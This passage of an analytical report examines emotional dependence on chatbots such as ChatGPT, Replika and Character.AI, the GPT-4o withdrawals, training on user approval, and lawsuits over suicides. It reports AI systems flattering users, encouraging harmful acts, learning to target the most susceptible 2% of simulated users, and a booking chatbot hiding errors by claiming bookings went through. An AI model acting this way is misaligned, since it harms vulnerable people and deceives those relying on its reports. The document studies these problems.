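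OpenAI's 0.15% is the closest of these figures to a rate of emotional dependence. The company says it distinguishes healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This definition is stricter than emotional use and includes elements of problematic use. But OpenAI says only that these users show *potential* signs. It warns that it accepts some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

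False positives matter a lot when a condition is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users are unhealthily attached. A detector correctly flags 900 of them, but also wrongly flags just 0.06% of the other 999,000, or about 600 people. It would flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15% of users, and two in five of them would not be unhealthily attached. These error rates are invented, since OpenAI's announcement doesn't give any. The detector could also miss attached users who never say anything revealing.

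The two OpenAI figures together suggest that only some of the flagged users' messages show signs of attachment. If these users sent as many messages as everyone else, the share would be about one in five. If they sent five times as many, it would be about one in 25. Someone who spends all day with ChatGPT could therefore be attached to it but use it mostly for other things.

Platformer applied the 0.15% rate to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. By December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and the same rate would give 1.8 million. But the rate may have changed, since OpenAI has replaced its models and trained the new ones to discourage exclusive attachment. Both estimates cover a single week, so the number of people affected at some point in a year could be considerably larger.

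The low rate also explains why a survey like Manoli and colleagues' could miss these people. If OpenAI's rate is right, a random sample of 101 ChatGPT users has an 86% chance of including nobody the company would flag. Heavy users are more likely to be attached, but we can still learn very little about the most attached users from that survey's average for love.

More people may be unhealthily attached to ChatGPT than to any companion app, but nobody has published the share of companion app users who are unhealthily attached. To match ChatGPT's 1.2 million, 10% of Character.AI's roughly 12 million monthly users would have to be similarly attached. For Replika, 3% of its 40 million accounts would be enough, though many of those must be dormant. Neither percentage seems outlandish for a product that people download for friendship or role-play.

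Even if Character.AI and ChatGPT had the same number of attached users, the risk to an individual user would be very different. If 10% of Character.AI's users and 0.15% of ChatGPT's were attached, a Character.AI user would be about 67 times as likely to be attached as a ChatGPT user. The totals would matter more to a health service estimating how many people might need help, and the individual risk would matter more to a parent deciding which app to allow.

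### The withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawals of GPT-4o are useful evidence about how attached some users were to it, because many people who are fond of a chatbot would not mind much if it disappeared. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got the model back, and OpenAI permanently removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

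Protest alone is weak evidence of attachment, because people also complain when a company redesigns their email. OpenAI (2026) said it restored GPT-4o partly because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model. A novelist might miss GPT-4o's suggestions simply because they were useful. Grief, attempts to preserve a particular companion, and indifference to a better replacement are much more specific signs of attachment.

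All three appear on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. About 250 of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed were about coping with updates and loss, and roughly 70 of those described rupture or bereavement. One user wrote that a week without their companion felt like "my heart was ripped from my chest". Others kept logs of important conversations, retold shared stories to the new model, or kept up small daily rituals to continue the relationship. Some found that GPT-5 could take on their companion's personality, while others said it was like talking to a stranger.

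Another user had applied for 13-hour work shifts to pay for a subscription and get their companion back. This looks more like emotional dependence than fondness. It also complicates the distinction between companies that charge for a relationship and those that charge for a capable tool, because this user wanted the subscription to regain a partner, although OpenAI never sold GPT-4o as one.

These reactions are very similar to those of Replika users after the 2023 change. The comparison is reasonably fair because the evidence in both cases comes from forums where the most attached users gather. It suggests that people who become attached to an assistant can grieve for it much as people grieve for a companion. The evidence doesn't show how often that happens, and the top-ranked posts on a forum probably overrepresent the most dramatic experiences.

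By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That would be 800,000 people if OpenAI meant 0.1% of its 800 million weekly users, and fewer if it meant daily users. Most users couldn't choose GPT-4o because it was available only to subscribers, so the share among those who could was higher. The figure also doesn't measure attachment, because some of these people preferred GPT-4o for their work, and some attached users had already moved their companions to newer models.

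GPT-4o had a reputation for telling people what they wanted to hear, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were protesting its retirement partly because its replacement seemed cold. Some of that coldness may have been deliberate, since OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and sycophancy. In tests on 507 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

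Those tests measured replies, not what happened to users afterwards. In the wider programme, clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of the answers they judged. In OpenAI's example of a good answer, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and the chatbot replies that it is there to add to what other people give the user, not to replace it. That is sensible advice for someone who has begun to avoid their friends, but a person who thinks of the chatbot as their spouse could easily take it as a rejection. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI couldn't stop crying after their AI husband of ten months turned them down.

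OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says GPT-4o remained available after its final retirement from ChatGPT through the API, which developers pay to use in their own software. People who could build a companion, as Feng and colleagues' interviewees had, could keep talking to GPT-4o. Subscribers who had only used the ChatGPT app had to learn to do the same, move to a newer model or give up their companion.

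## Does training on human approval encourage dependence?

People who mourned GPT-4o often missed its warmth, and training on human approval is one plausible source of that warmth. In the proposed path to dependence, people comparing chatbot replies tend to prefer warm and agreeable ones, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards those replies, so the chatbot becomes warmer and more agreeable. Its users then feel understood, confide in it more and come back more often. In time, some of them feel that they can't do without it. The company doesn't have to intend this, so it could happen with an assistant as easily as with a companion app.

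The evidence gets weaker along the way.

| Step | Best evidence | Has anyone shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer agreeable replies | Randomised experiments | Yes, at least for personal advice |
| Training on approval makes a chatbot more agreeable | OpenAI's account of a failed update; simulations | It can happen, but its usual size is unclear |
| Agreeable replies make people turn to the chatbot more | Randomised experiments lasting up to three weeks | Partly; stated preferences shift slightly |
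| Turning to the chatbot more leads to emotional dependence | Correlations | No |

### People's preference for agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done. On general questions about personal problems, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models did so a reported 48% more often, which apparently means percentage points.

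The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. That should worry anyone who wants an honest opinion from a chatbot, but it is less clear evidence of a bias towards agreement, because a model that answered at random would have sided with the writer about 50% of the time. A fairer test would also include writers whom the forum had cleared, to see whether the models wrongly blamed them as often as they wrongly sided with the others.

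The experiments on people are more informative. In one, described in a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told one version of the model to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and another to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

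This stated intention is the main evidence for the "dependence" in the paper's title. It is much weaker than feeling unable to cope without a chatbot, and people stated it after a single conversation. The comparison also favours the agreeable version, since the alternative had just told people they had behaved badly. The researchers left out a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

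Ibrahim and colleagues used a second model to strip affirming language out of GPT-4o's replies, then had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled versions: an agreeable one, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable version, compared with about a third if people had no preference. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

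So approval partly measures how a reply makes someone feel, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to measure quality. Training can also exaggerate a modest preference. If a company gave everyone the most popular of these three versions, it would also be flattering the 45.4% who had chosen something else.

Agreement may win approval for a single reply, while warmth may build a bond over weeks. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 804 people read a reply written in either a friendly, human style or a neutral, machine-like one. The friendly style made no significant difference to how right they felt or whether they wanted to return. But in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, relationship-seeking versions of a model made people more attached. No experiment has tested agreement and warmth together over weeks.

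Agreement could also increase reliance indirectly. Participants imagined a conflict, read either a critical or an agreeable reply, and then wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Someone who repeatedly fails to make up with friends might end up with fewer people to talk to, and more reason to talk to a chatbot. Nobody has followed people for long enough to see whether this happens.

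### How reweighting a score can change the winner

Developers usually combine several signals when they train an assistant on approval, and the balance between them matters a great deal. Suppose a user writes that he has stopped seeing his friends because the chatbot understands him better. One reply might agree that his friends sound exhausting and promise always to be there. Another might sympathise, then suggest ringing one of them this week.

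Trained reviewers score both replies for quality, and the developer adds a score based on how often users give such replies a thumbs-up.

| | Agreeable reply | Candid reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score, out of 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Thumbs-up score, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Combined score with 20% weight on thumbs-up | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Combined score with 50% weight on thumbs-up | 7.0 | 6.5 |

With a 20% weight on thumbs-up ratings, the candid reply scores higher, and training makes such replies more common. With a 50% weight, the agreeable reply scores higher. The two tie at 40%, so raising the weight from 39% to 41% would change which one training rewards, even though the reviewers' and users' opinions stayed the same. A developer could make this change because it reasonably wants to listen more to its users, and end up encouraging people to avoid their friends.

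### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The numbers in that example are invented, but OpenAI has described something similar happening to ChatGPT. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days of the incident, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024. For each update, staff usually test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal.

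Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company said this behaviour raised safety concerns, including emotional over-reliance. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took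 about 24 hours.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares a small group given the new version with everyone else. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they hadn't been asked to check for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update.

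Approval could therefore have pushed GPT-4o towards flattery through both the reward and the decision to launch. Testing whether people like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, because flattery makes people like the model.

The second of these also matters for engagement. Shi and colleagues argue that pursuing engagement leads companies to train chatbots to flatter. OpenAI's accounts of the update describe rewards based on ratings and other judgements of replies, and don't mention a reward for time spent. But they list "usage patterns" among the results the company looks at in A/B tests. A company could keep engagement out of the reward and still favour engaging models by launching the versions people use more.

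OpenAI wrote afterwards that it had learned how much people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. But the company already knew about the risk. An article reposted by AllSides (2024) describes OpenAI's report on GPT-4o, which warned of "emotional reliance" after people who tested its voice seemed sad to part from it. The two OpenAI–MIT studies had also come out a month before the update. OpenAI admits that it had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of its process for approving releases. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality problems in a model as grounds for stopping a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

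The episode is the best evidence from a commercial assistant that giving more weight to users' approval can make a model sycophantic. But several things changed at once, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison in which only the ratings differed. The episode also lasted less than a week and produced no measurements of users' dependence.

Part of OpenAI's explanation counts against the simplest version of the theory. If the primary reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, training with rewards doesn't always increase it. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that earlier research traced sycophancy "at least in part" to preference data that reward agreeable answers. Some sycophancy may come from the text that models learn from before any human feedback, but nobody has settled how much.

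### Models that learned whom to flatter

Before the April update, researchers had tried training models on thumbs-up ratings alone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had been through safety training and gave almost no harmful advice. Other language models simulated its users and rated its replies. The researchers retrained the chatbot on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

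In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot higher if it encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them, and by the end it was also advising them on how to do it.

It isn't very surprising that a chatbot learns to encourage harmful behaviour if every user rewards it for doing so. More worryingly, when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such replies and the other 98% preferred sound advice, the chatbot learned to distinguish the two groups. It encouraged the harmful behaviour of the 2% and kept giving sound advice to the rest.

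The researchers had described some of the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which helped it identify them. It still learned to target the susceptible group when the researchers didn't say they were gullible. If a commercial assistant learned to do the same, its most dependent users could receive its worst replies while the average across all users looked reassuring. Standard tests for sycophancy didn't distinguish the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users from the original model.

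Adding ordinary safety examples, even until they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in others. One chatbot that booked tickets had learned to hide booking errors by claiming that the booking had gone through. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk people out of travelling.

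None of these users were real, and the researchers decided in advance what each type of user would reward. Williams and colleagues show what training on such ratings does to a chatbot, but not how many real people would give them. The chatbot also learned to encourage things like drug use, rather than dependence on itself. Training might produce possessive replies in the same way if a few lonely users rewarded them, but this experiment did not test that.

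The study also suggests that it matters whose approval a company uses. Conversations judged by paid raters usually contain no information about the rater, so a chatbot trained on those judgments can only learn to please raters in general. Ordinary users have often told the chatbot a good deal about themselves. Adding ChatGPT users' thumbs-up ratings to training, as OpenAI did in April 2025, could in principle teach a model which kinds of people like which kinds of flattery. OpenAI hasn't reported that GPT-4o learned this.

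### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Even a thoroughly sycophantic assistant wouldn't necessarily make people dependent. The best test so far of the effects over time is another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. Often the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

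People were generally still more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from their chatbot, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the agreeable version than with the neutral one, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference seemed to come from people feeling understood. Those who used the agreeable version weren't significantly more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one.

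They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, but they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and their mood was no worse. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so it is hard to tell from the weekly answers whether the agreeable version made people less satisfied or the neutral one made them more satisfied.

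These results support the idea that agreeable replies make people somewhat keener to confide in a chatbot. They don't show that people became emotionally dependent on it, and dependence wasn't one of the study's main outcomes. Participants were also paid and talked to the chatbot on a fixed schedule, so they couldn't show growing attachment by coming back more often.

The chatbot had this effect even though it retained nothing between conversations. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties. That suggests a slight influence on many users, whereas emotional dependence appears to affect a few of them badly. Sycophancy could still contribute to those cases, but an average shift of a fifth of a standard deviation isn't evidence that it does.

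The OpenAI–MIT trial offers little support for the final step, because its link between dependence and heavy use could have run in either direction.

### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Chai Research runs a companion app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's much more direct attempt to keep people talking. The method is based on InstructGPT, OpenAI's early use of RLHF to make a model follow instructions.

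The team first trained GPT-J, an openly available language model, on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue had produced bland replies. Then they trained a reward model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had paid people to rank replies, which is slow and expensive. Chai instead labeled replies by what users did. A reply could count as engaging if the user sent another message afterwards, didn't ask for a different reply, or gave it enough stars.

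Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot produced several possible replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score:

reply sent = the candidate r for which R(r) is largest

R(r) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that reply r is engaging, given the conversation so far. The researchers used the reward model only to choose among the chatbot's replies, whereas RLHF uses one to train the chatbot. They described this as a first step towards such training.

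The researchers tested the reward model by randomly assigning users to a chatbot with or without it. The best version increased the average length of conversations by up to 70%. In groups of at least 10,000 new users followed for 30 days, the share who came back was more than 30% higher than without the reward model. These are large effects for a method that only picked among replies the chatbot could have given anyway.

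Companion apps and assistants can thus use closely related methods with different targets. The distinction isn't absolute, since Chai could also train on star ratings, which are a form of approval. But someone who gets a clear answer from an assistant may give it a thumbs-up and leave, whereas the simplest of Chai's rules counts the last reply in any conversation as a failure, even if the user left happily to meet a friend.

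The researchers measured only engagement, and longer conversations aren't the same as dependence. People may have returned to Chai because its stories had become more entertaining. In De Freitas and colleagues' later audit of how apps respond to goodbyes, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that produced any. Its models had probably changed by then, but the result is a reason not to assume that an app trained for engagement will manipulate users who try to leave.

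### What companion apps add by design

Training is only one influence on how a chatbot behaves. Companion companies also make obvious product decisions that encourage a relationship. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* lists avatars, emotional responses, customisable personalities and memory among the common features of companion apps. Replika and ChatGPT now share some of these features but not all.

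| Feature | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | An avatar and a personality that the user shapes | A choice of preset personalities, or the user's own instructions |
| Memory | Adapts to what the user has told it | Recalls details from earlier conversations |
| Voice | Spoken conversation | Spoken conversation |
| Relationship status | Friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor | None to choose from, though users can ask it to play a role |
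| Unprompted messages | Has told users that it missed them | Mostly waits for the user, but can send reminders they schedule |
| Paid intimacy | Romantic roles cost extra | Subscriptions buy more use and stronger models |

The features that make an assistant more useful may also make it harder to give up. ChatGPT gained voice conversations in 2023, memory in 2024 and preset personalities in 2025. With voice, a cook can use it while their hands are busy, and with memory, a programmer doesn't have to explain the same project every morning. In its 2024 report, quoted by AllSides, OpenAI acknowledged that completing tasks and remembering details created both "a compelling product experience" and a risk of dependence.

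There is little evidence that these features cause dependence. Memory made no difference to loneliness in Kirk and colleagues' trial. OpenAI says that memory has sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence that memory does so generally. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, assigning people to voice instead of text didn't clearly make them more dependent.

Selectable personalities raise a different problem. OpenAI promised them as part of its response to the April update, arguing that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users. This is sensible if people want different tones. But when Ibrahim and colleagues gave people a choice, most chose the sycophantic version, so offering a wide enough range of personalities could bring back the problem it was supposed to solve. That would depend on which personalities the company allows, and it could offer a friendly one that still disagrees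 with people.

The companion-app features that ChatGPT hasn't copied are the ones most closely tied to role-taking, the sense of responsibility that some Replika users felt for their companions. Researchers haven't yet isolated these features in an experiment, but the features seem at least as likely to cause dependence as a slight tendency to agree with users.

People became emotionally dependent on Replika before ChatGPT existed. Replika once ran on GPT-3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, as the title of Maples and colleagues' student survey indicates, and OpenAI hadn't trained the original GPT-3 on human approval. Luka may have used its customers' ratings to improve Replika's replies, so this isn't a perfect test. Still, RLHF of the kind used for assistants can't be necessary for emotional dependence and is at most one of several causes.

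### Training a chatbot to discourage reliance

The same method can also push a model in the opposite direction, because the algorithm reinforces whatever gets a high score. In the example of the man who had stopped seeing his friends, the agreeable reply scored 7.0 and the candid one 6.5 when thumbs-up ratings carried half the weight. If the developer deducts one point from replies that encourage isolation, the agreeable reply drops to 6.0, below the candid one, although users still prefer it.

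OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the April update, but a written rule affects a model only if training and testing enforce it. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI went further in October 2025 by training ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment to itself, using clinicians' advice on what unhealthy attachment looks like. heise online's *ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI would also include emotional dependence in the safety tests of future models.

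Anthropic has a similar rule. Under its published constitution, Claude should avoid flattery and avoid fostering reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Claude may not always follow these rules. A 2026 Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that sycophancy was most common in advice about relationships and that users can push the model towards validating them.

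OpenAI said that its October changes to ChatGPT, made with the help of more than 170 mental-health experts, cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* gives separate results for emotional reliance. Language models graded ChatGPT's replies, and the score was the share that didn't break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment. It rose from 0.507 for the 15 August version of GPT-5 to 0.976 for the 3 October version.

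The share of replies that broke the policy fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, which is strong evidence that a company can train a model to respond differently to people who seem too attached to it. The test isn't representative of normal use, so the August figure of 49.3% doesn't mean that half of ChatGPT's everyday replies encouraged dependence. But it does show that the model still had a lot of room for improvement in August, when OpenAI was already reporting progress on unhealthy reliance.

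The 0.976 score may overstate how well the model behaves, because OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the model to follow it, built the test and chose the models that graded it. A model can learn to satisfy a grader and still do worse in conversations unlike those in the test. Clinicians found a 42% improvement from GPT-4o to an updated GPT-5, much smaller than the 95% reduction implied by the automated scores. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the conversations and the older models differed, but the clinicians' result is probably the safer guide to how people would judge the replies.

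The average could also hide the kind of problem Williams and colleagues found, in which a chatbot behaves well with nearly everyone and badly with a few. To check for this, OpenAI would have to report results separately for people who already seem dependent, ideally after weeks of conversation.

These scores are also out of date. OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's everyday model more than once since October 2025, most recently on 6 August 2026, when new models succeeded GPT-5.5 Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). A good result for one model may not hold for the next. The April update, for example, undid the restraint in an earlier version of GPT-4o.

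Two outside studies are much better evidence of how people respond to sycophancy than of how sycophantic the current assistants are. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026, but they used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and told it how to behave. Cheng and colleagues tested models as companies had released them, including GPT-5, but they finished in August 2025, before OpenAI's October changes. An independent group could measure the current assistants' sycophancy fairly cheaply by repeating the same difficult conversations with each new model and having clinicians who don't work with the company judge the replies.

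## Have general-purpose assistants been tied to deaths and other severe harm?

Since August 2025, plaintiffs have blamed ChatGPT for at least eight suicides, the killing of an 83-year-old woman, a death from epilepsy and two mass shootings. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of them. Many of the complaints quote saved conversations, which are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote but much weaker evidence of its effects.

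### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Adam had first used ChatGPT for help with homework, according to Tech Justice Law, an organisation that has brought many of the cases against OpenAI. His parents say that the conversations became friendlier over several months and that Adam began to talk about his life. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their allegation that ChatGPT had by then become his "confidant and therapist".

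The Raines told the court that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever Adam expressed, Courthouse News reported. They blame features of GPT-4o including its first-person pronouns, its reassuring, empathetic tone and a memory that accumulated personal details, according to a case summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. They allege that OpenAI chose these features to make users psychologically dependent. They also accuse ChatGPT of giving Adam dangerous information and of "drawing him away from his real-life support system", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

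OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam's death was a tragedy but that ChatGPT had not caused it. The company said Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reported that OpenAI's lawyers also said he had disguised his intentions to get around the safety filters. They added that he had broken the terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

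The argument about the terms of use may matter to OpenAI's legal liability, but it has almost no bearing on whether ChatGPT's replies harmed the boy, because they could have done so whether or not he broke the terms. His earlier suicidal thoughts are much more relevant because they make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. But they don't settle the question, since a person already at risk may also be more easily harmed by a bad reply.

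The numbers that both sides cite are not conclusive. In CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, Matthew Raine said that Adam mentioned suicide roughly 250 to 270 times in seven months and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,300 times. Some of ChatGPT's mentions were presumably in replies advising him to get help. But 100 such replies don't show that the others were harmless, and they suggest that the system repeatedly detected danger while the conversations continued.

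OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that some safeguards might fail in longer conversations. If so, dependence could make dangerous replies more likely, because attached users are more likely to have long conversations.

### Later lawsuits by families and users

On 6 November 2025, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Their lawyers said the seven had first used ChatGPT for things like schoolwork, recipes, work and spiritual guidance, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

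The next month, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and directed them at her, according to Fortune (2025). Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, had killed her and then himself in August 2025. His estate sued separately in federal court.

Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June over the suicide of a user named Alice, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to "foster emotional dependency" and to become an "irreplaceable, addictive confidant".

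Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further cases in October 2026. Mariah Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works wanted a reliable source of information. Both allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which they are recovering. The third case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists a fourth suit, which the organisation filed that week on behalf of a man who says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him.

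Mathias's case differs from Adam's. For nearly three years he had used ChatGPT only occasionally, for homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). In January 2026 he asked it about Stoicism, and his family alleges that over three months it steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about death. They say he had no history of mental illness and no pattern of excessive use. If so, ChatGPT may have influenced his beliefs without him feeling that he needed it.

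He also brought up suicide with ChatGPT on 30 March, more than six weeks after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o. Many of the other complaints blame GPT-4o in particular, but his last conversations must have been with a newer model.

### Lawsuits by nine states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accuses the company and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

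On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They coordinated the lawsuits and used the same outside lawyers, and the complaints share long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix point out. The states mainly claim that OpenAI promised safety, especially to parents, when its product was harmful. They cite some models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent.

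Nine states have sued OpenAI, and emotional dependence is only one of their many complaints. They also object to bad medical and tax advice, the collection of children's data, and AI agents that have broken into computer systems. TheWrap reported that the states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices, and that Arkansas also wants to restrict the development of self-improving models.

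Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities, according to Arab News. That would resemble the isolation from other people that the Raines describe.

### What courts had decided by December 2026

Most rulings so far have been procedural. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 California state court cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets one judge manage related cases and is not a ruling on whether the plaintiffs are right.

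In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss the case brought by Soelberg's estate. OpenAI had argued that it duplicated the case brought by his mother's estate, but Seeborg found the claims different enough for both to continue. He didn't decide whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death or Soelberg's suicide, but Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him explaining that the two questions aren't necessarily the same.

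The same month, a judge ruled in a stalking case brought by a woman who feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

The Raines' lawsuit was still ongoing in August 2026, a year after they filed it. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families in San Francisco were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No settlement or trial date in these cases seems to have been public by then.

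It is unsettled whether ChatGPT is legally a product, which matters because product-liability law generally doesn't cover services. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the coordinated cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The judge in Garcia had let product claims against Character.AI proceed because they concerned the app's design.

Claims about design have already succeeded against social media companies. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a child, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed her regardless of the content on it. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* warns that courts may treat language models differently. Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot, since OpenAI's training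 shapes both how warm ChatGPT sounds and what it tells people to do.

This gives lawyers a reason to emphasise dependence. Memory and a human-like tone sound like design features, whereas a specific piece of bad advice sounds more like speech. A complaint that emphasises dependence may therefore reflect legal strategy as well as what happened to the user.

### Dependence, delusions and dangerous advice

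The complaints mainly allege that ChatGPT harmed users by fostering dependence, reinforcing delusions, or giving dangerous information or advice. The allegation about dependence most clearly matches the criticism of companion apps. The other two can apply to a chatbot the user has no feelings for, so they are weaker evidence that assistants and companions cause the same harm. If true, they still describe severe harm.

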